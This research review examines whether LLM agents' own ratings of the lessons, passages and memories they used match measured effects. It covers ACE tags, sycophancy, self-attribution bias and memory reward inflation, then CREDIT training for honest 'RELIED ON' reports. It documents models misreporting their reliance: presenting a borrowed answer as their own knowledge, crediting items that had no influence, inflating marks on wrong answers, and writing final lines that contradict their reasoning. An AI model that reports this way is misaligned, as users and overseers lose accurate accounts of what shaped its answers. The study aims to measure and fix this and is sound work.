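A system can avoid relying on a model's opinion by crediting every lesson it retrieved with the reward the agent earned, but this can't separate the effects of lessons that appear together. In the invoice example, the agent succeeds in 60% of runs with all three notes, so each note would get an average credit of 0.6, although their measured benefits are +60, −30 and 0 points. The credits will vary if the system retrieves different notes for different tasks, but a note retrieved mainly for easy tasks will look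 better than one retrieved for hard ones. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *MemCredit* that most methods that learn from rewards score reusable skills or a whole series of memory updates, not the individual memory at a particular decision.

None of these methods compares how often the agent succeeds with a lesson and without it. A "successful use" in Dynamic Cheatsheet, for example, may be a task that the agent would have completed anyway.

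### Testing the tags against task success

Pham and colleagues made this comparison for ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet. They ran three open models on AppWorld, the household benchmark ALFWorld, and the simulated online shop WebShop. In each of 19 settings, the system wrote three playbooks, mostly from the same training tasks in a different order.

The playbooks' effects varied widely. With Qwen3.8-27B on the household tasks, one ACE playbook raised success from 74.9% to 97.5%. On AppWorld, when the Reflector saw only whether each task had passed, all three of that model's playbooks lowered success, the worst by 69.6 points, from 78.4% to less than 9%. When the Reflector saw the result of every test, one playbook raised success to 82.5% and the other two lowered it to 58.9% and 30.0%.

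Zhang, Hu and colleagues had reported that ACE improved results on agent tasks by 10.6% on average. Both findings can be true, because a procedure can help on average with one model and still produce some very bad playbooks with others. But testing whole playbooks can't show whether the tags on individual lessons are accurate.

If agents' "helpful" tags were reliable, a developer could repair a harmful playbook by keeping the lessons with the highest share of those tags. Pham and colleagues tried this, cutting each playbook to 40% of its length. The original playbook did harm in four of ACE's 11 settings, and the shortened one still did harm in three of those four.

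The table shows average scores out of 100 for different ways of choosing what to give the agent. The methods that select lessons from one playbook could each keep up to 40% of its length.

| What the agent received | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | All 19 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Whole playbook | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Lessons the system's own ratings favoured | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
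| Lessons most similar to the task | 50.0 | 58.9 | 53.8 |
| Lessons picked at random | 50.9 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| Lessons with a measured positive effect | 61.9 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Best of three whole playbooks, or none | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| Full method: best of the measured selections, whole playbooks, or none | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

Choosing lessons by the agent's own ratings worked no better than choosing them at random. This is stronger evidence against the ratings than the comparison with the full method, which scored 66.9, because the full method also wrote three playbooks and tested the candidates on practice tasks. The ratings were only used to choose lessons from a given playbook. When the researchers used a single playbook and measured its lessons' effects by including groups of them at random, the average was 61.6.

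Most of the remaining gain came from testing complete playbooks and using the best one, or none if they all did harm. For Dynamic Cheatsheet, selecting lessons by measured effect did no better than keeping the whole playbook. Pham and colleagues suggest that its lessons are harder to separate because the model rewrites them together. A developer who can run only one kind of test should probably test whole playbooks.

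Across 81 groups of ACE lessons, the rank correlation between the number of "helpful" tags and the measured effect was only 0.21, where 1 means both rank the groups in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. The most harmful groups had more "helpful" tags than all but the most helpful groups.

### A rule with 123 helpful tags

One ACE lesson for AppWorld was to "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument" when calling `complete_task`, which ends every task. But many AppWorld tasks require only an action, such as removing songs from a playlist, and no answer. An agent that supplies an answer to such a task can fail it even if it has done everything else correctly.

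The Reflector tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. The rule belonged to a group of 14 lessons, and including the group in the agent's prompt lowered success by about 32 points. The agent gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that required no answer when the group was included, compared with 37.5% when it wasn't. Other lessons in the group may have contributed, but the agent's behaviour changed exactly as it would if the agent were following the rule.

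Pruning by tags could hardly have removed the rule, because it had helpful tags and no harmful ones. It also had more chances than most lessons to collect tags, since every task ends with the call it describes. A rule for a rare situation might prevent a failure each time it applies and still collect few tags.

The Reflector wasn't shown which test an unsuccessful attempt had failed. When Pham and colleagues showed it the result of each test, it never wrote a rule like this one, but two of the three playbooks that the same model wrote with that feedback still did harm.

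Telling a model whether a task succeeded doesn't necessarily improve its judgment of which lessons helped. The researchers had Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator choose which lessons to keep from an ACE playbook, either judging success for itself or knowing how each task had ended. Across the three settings that tested both versions, all with the small Qwen3.5-9B, the average score was 35.9 when the curator judged success for itself and 26.6 when it knew the outcome. Measured selection averaged 37.4 on the same playbooks. Even when the curator knows whether the agent succeeded, it has to guess what each lesson contributed.

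Qwen3.5-9B, however, tagged most of its harmful rules as harmful. One group of its AppWorld lessons, which lowered success by about 5 points, had 920 harmful tags and 271 helpful ones. In that setting, the score was 19.8 without a playbook and 13.5 with the whole playbook. The best of eight ways of using the tags raised it to 41.3, while measured selection reached 22.2. The 41.3 is optimistic because the researchers picked the best of the eight using the final test tasks, but it does show that tags can sometimes contain useful information.

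The same model's WebShop tags were less useful, although it again tagged the worst group mostly as harmful. The best of the eight ways of using them raised the score from 24.3 to 31.0, still well below the 43.8 the agent scored without a playbook. Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, gave its three harmful groups of AppWorld lessons 2,363 helpful tags and 2 harmful ones. A developer therefore can't assume that different models' tags are equally reliable, and the larger models' tags were more misleading here. The study covered only three open models, so frontier models might rate their lessons better.

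### Choosing passages before answering

Judging a passage should be easier than judging a lesson, because the model has the question and can compare the passage with its existing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues gave four models 20 passages per question and asked each to pick the useful ones. The instructions defined a useful passage as one that contributed to a correct answer and contained information the model lacked. In the most successful version, the prompt included all the passages and a draft answer.

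Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answered slightly more questions correctly with the passages they had picked than with all 20 (59.5% versus 58.6% for Llama, and 61.4% versus 59.9% for Qwen). But when the models judged passages one at a time, Llama did slightly worse with its own selection than with all 20. The models also tended to pick too many passages.

The researchers then exchanged the selections between models. Models generally did better with passages that a stronger model had picked than with their own selections, which should have suited them best if they could identify the information they lacked. On 2WikiQA, a set of questions that often require facts from several articles, Llama-3.1-8B answered 36.4% correctly with its own selection and 41.3% with Qwen3-32B's.

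Most of the differences were small and there were exceptions, although Zhang and colleagues call this trend universal. On Natural Questions, for example, Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher with its own selection (58.6%) than with Qwen3-32B's (58.0%). The results still suggest that the models were mainly judging how useful a passage would be to any reader, and that stronger models are better at this. They also fit the view that a model's report about itself is an inference another model could make.

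Models did much better with passages that had measurably improved their own answers than with either kind of selection. Given only such passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.7% on 2WikiQA and 76.2% on Natural Questions, compared with 59.0% on Natural Questions when it selected passages itself. The researchers needed the correct answers to identify the helpful passages, so self-report can't fairly be expected to match these scores. Still, the gap shows how much useful evidence the models failed to pick out from the 20 passages.

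### Following an instruction without benefiting from it

Developers often write lessons for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads when it starts work. The file typically describes the code, how to test it, and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain such a file.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from less well-known ones. The agents worked either without a file or with one that an agent had generated. For the 138 tasks, a third condition used the file that the repository's developers had written. Hidden tests checked the agents' code.

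The agents followed the instructions well. They explored and tested more, which raised costs by more than 20% on average, but they did not solve significantly more tasks. With agent-written files, the success rate was 0.5% lower on the first set of tasks and 2% lower on the second. With the developers' files, it was 2.4% higher. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. These significance tests don't support the claim, made in the abstract of another version of *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, that context files tend to reduce success.

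An agent that said it had relied on the file would usually have been right, because the file changed how it worked. But if it had called the file helpful for the same reason, it would have been guessing. A model that reads the record afterwards has a similar problem, because it can see that the agent ran extra tests but not whether the agent would have failed without them.

A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), compared runs with no context file, runs with the whole file in the prompt, and runs in which the agent could look up guidance in several smaller files. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its attempts with no file, 55.6% with the whole file and 55.6% with lookup. Codex solved 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%, in the same order. With only 17 tasks, the study had just a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

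In one of the three repositories, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with the file in its prompt and 1.7 times when it could look up the guidance. The average time per attempt fell from about 45 minutes to 34. Khatri found this pattern after the fact in a handful of tasks, but the mechanism is plausible. The warning may well have saved time, even though it didn't help the agent solve the tasks. A "helpful" tag alone doesn't distinguish between saving time and helping to solve the task.

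Khatri also examined attempts that failed only a few tests and found that the agents mostly lacked skill, not information. In one task, the right solution was to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried requests after they failed. An accurate description of the repository would not have corrected that choice.

### Lessons that agents barely use

Some lessons don't help because the agent largely ignores what they say. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined four memory systems, including ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, that can give an agent full records of earlier successful attempts, short lessons drawn from earlier attempts, or both. They altered one kind of material at a time and checked whether the agent's results changed. They shuffled the steps in the records or substituted records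 from unrelated tasks, and replaced the lessons with corrupted text, irrelevant advice or strings of meaningless symbols.

Damaging the full records usually lowered success substantially, while damaging the short lessons usually made little difference. This held for both small and larger models.

ReasoningBank is a system that stores only short lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four types of web task, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols did little harm and sometimes improved results slightly. Apparently, having some text in the part of the prompt meant for lessons helped, regardless of its content.

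A test that only removes such a lesson would therefore find a benefit, and a developer would conclude that its advice was good. To check whether the content matters, researchers need another run that replaces the lesson with unrelated text of similar length. Guo and colleagues similarly note that their own removal tests measure the effect of including an item, so the results may partly reflect its length and position.

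These findings seem to conflict with Pham and colleagues' finding that short lessons could change success by tens of points. One possible reason is that the lessons differed in how specific they were. A rule about what to pass to `complete_task` specifies exactly what to do at a step that occurs in every task, while Zhao and colleagues found that many of the lessons they examined were vague or generic.

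Another reason may be that Zhao and colleagues mostly used the agent's average success to judge whether it was using its lessons. If a lesson rescues some attempts and ruins as many others, damaging it will leave the average unchanged even though the agent was using it. They found attempts that failed with the lessons and succeeded without them, so an agent can evidently be misled by advice that has little effect on its average success. In some of these attempts, the agent drifted towards a goal the lessons suggested instead of the one the user had set. In others, it followed an outdated assumption about a web page without looking at the page, or stopped early because the lessons had led it to expect a certain result.

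### Relevance and the situation

A model that can't tell which items helped may judge them by how relevant they look, which is also how many memory systems choose what to retrieve. In the table above, choosing the lessons most similar to the task worked no better than choosing at random. Relevance is a better but still imperfect guide for passages. On two of the three question sets where Zhang and colleagues tested this, only about half of the passages that human annotators had marked as the right evidence improved a given model's answer.

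Guo and colleagues measured how much a memory helped at individual decisions. Each memory came from earlier in the same task, such as an observation, a constraint or a failed action. They ran the household simulator from exactly the same state twice, once with the memory in the prompt and once without it, and compared the rewards that followed. They made 1,041 of these comparisons across 45 tasks.

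In 86.9% of these comparisons, the memory made no measurable difference. The correlation between how relevant a memory was to the current situation and how much it helped was −0.011, practically zero. It was −0.19 in one part of the data and +0.14 in another, so relevance might be a weak guide in some tasks and a misleading one in others.

Whether the agent had just failed mattered more. The average benefit of a memory was 0.176 after a failure and 0.029 otherwise. A note that the agent has already tried a locked drawer helps when it is about to try the drawer again, but not a few steps later when it is washing a plate, even though the note is still accurate.

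The researchers trained a small program to predict a memory's benefit from features such as its age, its type and its overlap with other memories in the prompt. On tasks it hadn't seen, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the measured benefits. Even so, the agent completed 86.6% of household tasks when its memories were chosen by a version of the program that didn't use explicit information about failures, compared with 65.7% when BM25, a standard keyword search, chose them under the same length limit. When the limit was 50% higher, the choice of memories mattered less because more of the candidates fit, and the scores were 90.3% and 81.3%.

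Whether stored experience helps also depends on the kind of task. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on 100 2WikiQA questions. It answered 62% correctly with its stored experience intact and 63–65% after they damaged either the full records or the short lessons. Agents depended on such records in household tasks, but the records made little difference here, probably because the model already knew enough to answer.

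A running total of tags can't show when a lesson helps, because it combines every situation in which the lesson came up. A lesson might be essential after a failed payment and useless in every other task, and its total would mostly reflect the other tasks. To be useful, a rating would need to record both the situation and whether the lesson helped, and the system would need enough comparisons in similar situations to check the rating.

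## Why self-ratings tend to be favourable

In Pham and colleagues' study, the two larger models gave their most harmful groups of lessons almost nothing but "helpful" tags. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Deference: the model goes along with whoever supplied the information or asks about it. Its ratings should then change with that person's apparent opinion.
- Self-favouring: the model rates its own work too highly. Its ratings should fall when the same work seems to be someone else's, and an unrelated model should be less generous.
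- A missing comparison: the model never sees what would have happened without the item, so it judges by how plausible the item looks. Its ratings should then depend on how sensible the item sounds and hardly at all on who wrote it or who is asking. They should improve only if the model gets evidence about runs without the item.

All three could be true at once. In particular, a model with no comparison has little evidence to counter a user's opinion or a favourable assessment of its own work.

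### Deference to the user

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines sycophancy as going too far to suit what the user seems to want or believe, even against good judgment.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) shows that two models favoured the user's side in a dispute. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about cleaning, with a full account from each party. They asked the models which party they would side with, and changed only which account was labelled "my side" and which "their side". They measured preferences in log-odds, a scale on which a 1% chance and a 99% chance are about 9.2 apart. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4.1's preference by an average of 9.3 and that of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by 16.1.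 An instruction not to be sycophantic made GPT-4.1 overcorrect and lean against the user by 5.9.

By the same logic, a developer who asks "did my notes help?" might get a more favourable answer than one who asks about a colleague's notes. This is an inference, since no published study appears to have tested whether models defer to the user when rating supplied information. There is also some evidence against it, because most of the frontier models that Zhou and colleagues tested rarely credited a user's guess that had determined their answer, which models that flattered users would readily do.

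Experiments by Shapira and colleagues suggest that deference is not mainly an attempt to please. The researchers took questions that four frontier models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but they adopted it far more often when it seemed to come from an expert or a reference work. The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, which made little difference to how much the user's mistaken belief swayed them.

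On this view, the model treats the user's opinion as evidence and gives it too much weight. A rater could also give too much weight to other features of its prompt, such as a question that presupposes the notes were useful. Earlier ratings may also influence it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how a score that remains in a model's context can bias its next score. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced this bias in the one combination of model and task on which the study tested them. If a memory system shows the rater how many "helpful" tags a lesson already has, an early mistaken tag could therefore lead to more.

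A rater told to resist the user's opinion might also ignore good evidence that a lesson had helped or done harm. In a test where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from more credible sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but the models that then followed the user less often also followed reliable sources less often.

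### Favouring its own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own. They had models write code patches to fix real software issues and rate how correct each patch was. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. The rating took place in one of three settings:

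- a new conversation, in which the user presented the patch;
- the same response in which the model wrote the patch;
- a later turn of the conversation in which the model had written it.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a new conversation, 0.89 in the same response and 0.92 in a later turn.

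The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, which made the ratings less useful for finding mistakes. Adding a point to every rating would not have changed the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the ratings.

The layout of the conversation alone can't explain the result. When a model rated another model's patches in the same layouts, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code had little effect. In a test of security-risk ratings, average scores typically stayed within half a point on a 10-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

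The bias was not universal. Ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, and seven were harsher on average when the conversation presented the essays as their own.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that models' ratings depend on whose work they are told they are rating. Each of ten models chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so writing style could not reveal who had made a selection. The models then rated the selections. Without labels, most of them gave their own selections higher scores on average. This preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. But selections labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on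 a 7-point scale than those labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's, and six models did both.

These two studies conflict less than they seem. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a 7-point scale, while half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues called a difference of that size small because the structure of the conversation had a much larger effect. Judging story ingredients is also more a matter of taste than judging code, so a label may have more influence.

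A model may still be a biased rater in a new conversation. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of older open models judged pairs of texts. After correction for quality, each family favoured its own members' texts by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. More than half of this preference was associated with how probable the judge found the wording. That may explain why Chae and colleagues, who kept the wording the same for everyone, found no preference without labels. A playbook lesson is text written by a model, so Awuni and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to how a model would rate its own lessons.

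None of these studies asked models to rate the information they had used. The case closest to them is an agent that finishes a task and is then asked, in the same conversation, which notes helped. The agent is partly judging its own work, so Khullar and colleagues' results give reason to expect favourable ratings. In ACE, however, the Reflector is a separate role that reads a record of the attempt. If it receives that record in a new prompt, self-attribution bias should be weak and is unlikely to explain most of the misleading tags.

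### The run that the rater never sees

The Reflector gave 123 "helpful" tags to the rule that told the agent always to supply an answer when finishing a task. A sincere rater with no stake in the matter could easily have made the same mistake.

Such a rater would read that the agent followed the rule, ended the task and passed, so the rule would seem to have worked. In another record the agent followed the rule and failed, but any of the dozens of other calls it made could have been the cause. The rater has no record in which the agent left the answer blank and passed, so it has no evidence connecting the failures with the rule. Pham and colleagues point out that the Reflector sees the agent follow a lesson but not the downsides of following it.

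An item's measured benefit is the agent's success rate with the item minus its success rate without it. Every record the rater reads comes from a run with the item, so even a perfect reading of thousands of records gives only the first rate, and the rater has to guess the second. If the agent succeeds in 50% of runs with the item, its success rate without the item could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the benefit could be anywhere from +50 to −50 points.

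A cautious rater could tag every lesson as neutral, as the Reflector was free to do. That would often be right, since Guo and colleagues found that a memory made no measurable difference in 87% of their comparisons. Ratings probably tend to be favourable instead because of how lessons get into a playbook. A model writes a lesson because it seems like good advice, so a similar model that later judges it by how sensible it seems will usually approve. Approval is also more likely because the records often show the agent following the advice and succeeding, while any harm may only be visible in comparison with other runs.

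A rater might try to imagine the run without the item, but models seem to be bad at this. Christian and Mazor gave two models yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They then asked the models what they would have decided without these details. These estimates were further from the models' real answers without the details than the answers they gave with the details. The average error rose from 3.9 to 9.2 in log-odds for GPT-4.1 and from 1.3 to 5.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both are older models, and a single decision is much simpler than an agent's run. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports, from informal observation, that models are also often wrong when they predict their own answers to altered inputs.

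Showing the models what they would have decided without the information worked much better. When GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B were given the decision of a copy that had not received the person's race and gender, they mostly followed it, and their errors fell below the original level. In the disputes, the copy was not told which party was the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict in 83% of cases when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it favoured the other party. So the lack of this comparison accounts for much of the bias, but models can still defer somewhat to the user once they have it.

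A rater sometimes does not need a comparison because the record shows the cause. For example, if the record contains an error message that the task accepts no answer, the rater can easily see what went wrong. This may be why the Reflector never wrote such a rule when it could see the result of each test. The missing comparison matters most when an item does harm that leaves no visible sign.

### How favourable scores can compound

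A favourable rating does more damage if it determines what an agent reads next. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store past answers, mark them as correct or incorrect, and consult them on later tasks. The study measured whether the marks were right, not whether the stored answers helped, but helpfulness tags could create the same kind of feedback loop.

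Let r be the agent's own mark for a stored answer and U the true value, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The inflation is b = r − U, and n is how often the answer influences later tasks. Asadolahi and colleagues use the term "Echo Gap" for a memory that meets two conditions:

E[b | U = 0] > 0 and Cov(b, n | U = 0) > 0

The first condition means that incorrect answers get marks that are too high on average. The second means that the incorrect answers with the most inflated marks tend to have the most influence later.

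On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these figures because they did not establish the correct answers the same way for each model.

If a system retrieves the highest-scoring memories, an inflated mark can make a wrong answer come up more often. If it retrieves by similarity but shows the agent the marks, the wrong answer comes up no more often, but the agent can rely on it more. For example, if an agent gives three times as much weight to memories marked correct, marking a wrong answer correct triples its influence.

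#### Do the errors feed on themselves?

The researchers built a simple model of the loop and estimated its quantities on BIRD, a benchmark in which agents write database queries to answer questions. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate is

e = e₀ + κp

where e₀ is the error rate with a memory free of errors and κ measures how strongly wrong memories increase it. If the agent trusts a share ℓ of its wrong answers and a share s of its right ones, the share of newly trusted memories that are wrong is

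eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

The estimates were e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. At first, the share of trusted memories that are wrong is 0.32 × 0.76 / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.90), or 28%. The wrong memories raise the error rate to 43%, so 39% of the next trusted memories are wrong. The share eventually settles at 45%. The researchers observed 42%, which they take as evidence that the errors compounded.

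However, the observed share could arise without feedback. An agent without a memory got 47.6% of the same questions wrong. If it had marked its answers with the same values of ℓ and s, 43% of those it trusted would have been wrong. The estimate of 28% depends on the assumption that an error-free memory would reduce the error rate to 32%. That 32% may be too low, because questions that resemble ones the agent has already answered correctly may be easier. The researchers found that κ was positive at every level of difficulty, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

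An intervention gives better evidence that inflated marks do harm. The researchers lowered the marks of memories that showed signs of error, such as a query that failed to run, returned nothing or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. They changed nothing else about the agent's memories or instructions.

| Agent | Accuracy on BIRD |
|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% |
| Memory with the agent's own marks | 54.0% |
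| Memory with corrected marks | 56.9% |

The correction improved accuracy by 1.9 points with one order of questions and by 3.9 points with another. The agent was therefore less accurate with its own marks than with corrected ones, although a memory with inflated marks was still slightly better than no memory.

If a system always includes the lessons with the best helpfulness tags, it stops producing runs without them, so nobody can tell from its ordinary records whether those lessons help. Leaving a lesson out of some runs at random would provide the missing comparison.

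### Tests that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about ratings of context items. The table assumes that each test changes only one thing.

| Test | If the model defers | If it favours its own work | If it lacks the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the wording of the question | Ratings follow the wording | Little change | Little change |
| Hide who wrote the item or did the task | Ratings change if this hides the user's role | Ratings become less favourable | Little change |
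| Use a rater in a new conversation | Little change if the user's opinion is still visible | Ratings become less favourable | Little change |
| Add a placebo item | Credit if the user seems to like it | Credit if it seems to be the model's own | Credit if it sounds sensible |

A researcher could reverse the wording by asking some raters which notes helped and others which notes did harm. Varying the user's stated opinion of the notes would also be useful. Christian and Mazor's swap of "my side" and "their side" is a good model for this, but applying it to ratings of context items is still a proposal.

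Hiding authorship is more complicated, because the rater may have written the note, done the task, both or neither. A study would need to test all four combinations to show which kind of authorship matters. Khullar and colleagues varied the apparent authorship of code, and Chae and colleagues did the same for story selections and research proposals. Such a test for context items has also only been proposed.

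Khullar and colleagues have also compared new and continuing conversations for code, but nobody appears to have done so for context items. A study of context items should include raters from other model families. Asadolahi and colleagues' work offers a hint of what it might find. They had three OpenAI models re-mark Claude Haiku 4.5's answers. Although these models were not marking their own work, the errors of the two larger ones correlated at about 0.3 with the inflation in Haiku's marks. Averaging all three models' marks did not remove the correlation. Some of it arises because the researchers measured both against the same correct answers. The rest suggests that different models judge the same wrong answers plausible.

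A placebo item would be the most direct test of whether a rater judges by plausibility, though this test is also only a proposal. The researcher could add a note to the record after the run had finished, so that it could not have helped. In the invoice example, this could be the missing-record note, added to the record of an agent that had checked for missing records without any reminder. A second placebo could give irrelevant advice, such as how to book flights. If the rater credited the first note but not the second, it would be judging by plausibility. Nisbett and Wilson's readers did something similar when they said the passage about the messy crib had made the extract more moving.

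Finally, a researcher could show the rater matching runs without the item, to supply the missing comparison. If the ratings remained too favourable, deference or self-favouring would be the more likely cause. This is also a proposal, and the rater would usually need more than one matching run because an agent's results vary between runs.

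## Training models to report what they relied on

Removal tests supply the comparison that models lack when they report on their own sources. Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT (Counterfactual Relabeling for Dependence on Information Training), turns the results of these tests into training examples.

### How CREDIT works

1. The model answers a question that comes with one context item, such as a user's suggestion, and ends with a "RELIED ON:" line.
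2. The researchers use their four-answer removal test to label the item as influential or not, and drop the unscored cases.
3. They replace the closing line with a correct one and leave the reasoning and the answer as the model wrote them.
4. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on the corrected responses.

Suppose a model answers "Lisbon" when a user suggests it, but answers "Porto" all four times without the suggestion. The corrected line names the suggested answer and adds "I would not have given this answer without it." If the model instead answers "Lisbon" all four times without the suggestion, the line becomes "RELIED ON: none", even if the model had originally credited the user.

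The labels come from the model's own behaviour, so nobody has to annotate examples by hand, but each model needs its own set of labels. The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI system. When an example has only one item, removing it leaves just the question, so the same four answers to the question alone can be used to label every kind of item paired with it. Qwen3-8B's training set had 27,498 examples, with at most two non-influential examples for each influential one, which limits how well a model could do by always writing "none".

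### Results with user suggestions

CREDIT improved all four open models that Zhou and colleagues trained. The main test used 105 questions that were not in the training data.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
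| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Two more training runs of Qwen3-8B scored 0.87 and 0.90. With so few questions, the gain for Qwen3-14B could be due to chance, but its score also rose from 0.74 to 0.88 on 500 other questions. On the 1,708 questions used to test the frontier models, the trained models scored 0.79–0.81, while no frontier model scored above 0.66. Nobody has yet tried CREDIT on a frontier model.

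The trained models did worse when the answer agreed with the suggestion, which is when users most need the report. On those answers in the larger test, training improved Qwen3-8B from 0.52 to 0.74, Qwen3-14B from 0.61 to 0.75, and the Qwen-based DeepSeek model from 0.55 to 0.69. Asking the untrained models whether they knew the answer was a much less reliable way to detect influence, scoring 0.56–0.63.

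For some models but not others, the closing line works better than checking whether the answer matches the suggestion. When the suggestion was correct, the trained Qwen models scored 0.72–0.83, well above the matching rule, which is close to chance in these cases. But the two DeepSeek models seemed to rely much more on suggestions, so when their answer matched the suggestion, the suggestion had usually influenced it. Over all suggestions in the larger test, the matching rule scored 0.87 and 0.82 for these two models, while their own reports scored 0.80 and 0.79. The closing line is therefore most useful from a model that often knows the answer already.

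These results don't show that the models observe their own processing, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that they do. Among answers that adopted the suggestion, a simple classifier that used only the question and the suggested answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.78 whether the suggestion had influenced the model. Adding the model's closing line raised this to 0.87. Much of what that line conveys can therefore be inferred from the question and the suggested answer.

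### What produced the improvement

The researchers ran several controls on Qwen3-8B to find out which part of the training mattered. In one, they gave each training example the corrected closing line from another example chosen at random. The model learned the format but scored 0.50, so the improvement depended on each line matching the removal tests for its own example. The untrained model scored 0.51 when told to name an item only if its answer would change without it.

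In another control, Zhou and colleagues moved the acknowledgment into the model's reasoning. They used a version of verbalization fine-tuning, which Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They added a sentence to the reasoning in each influential example saying that the user's suggestion was shaping the answer. After training, the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its closing lines had a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

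This control may have taught the model to write "none", because the training examples kept their original closing lines and 59% of the influential ones read "none". The researchers therefore repeated the training without teaching the closing line. The reasoning scored 0.73 and the closing lines still scored 0.50. This is good evidence that a model can learn to acknowledge an influence in its reasoning without learning to tell the user about it.

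Training on the final answer and closing line, without the reasoning, worked as well as training on the whole response (0.88). Training on just the closing line did not work, because the model gave no answer in 109 of 120 test responses. Labels based on one new answer instead of four still gave 0.83, so a developer could prepare the training data with much less computation.

### The remaining errors

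After training, Qwen3-8B still misreported the influence of about one item in six (339 of 2,121) across user suggestions and five other kinds of information. Nearly all the items it falsely credited agreed with its answer. For example, it credited a user's suggestion that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses, although it gave that number all four times it was asked without the suggestion. Among items that had not influenced its answer, it credited 19% of those that agreed with the answer and 0.4% of those that did not.

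In most of the omissions the researchers examined, the model presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge. For example, when asked without help which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, it answered Bobby Ewing all four times. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer and wrote "none" in its report of what it had relied on.

Training also made the model's final line less consistent with its reasoning. The model often drafts its closing line in its reasoning. Among responses with such a draft, the final line contradicted it in 26% after training, compared with 2% before. In one case, a tag attached to the question named Fidel Castro as the leader whom Ramón Mercader assassinated. Without the tag, the model would have said Leon Trotsky. It answered "Fidel Castro" and correctly credited the tag in its reasoning, but wrote "none" in its final line. A developer who can read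 the reasoning should therefore compare it with the final line.

### Other kinds of information

Training on user suggestions alone made Qwen3-8B worse at reporting some other sources. Training on all four kinds of item avoided this and improved reports about two other kinds that were not in the training data. The table gives the model's balanced accuracy for each.

| Kind of information | Untrained | Trained on suggestions only | CREDIT |
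|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
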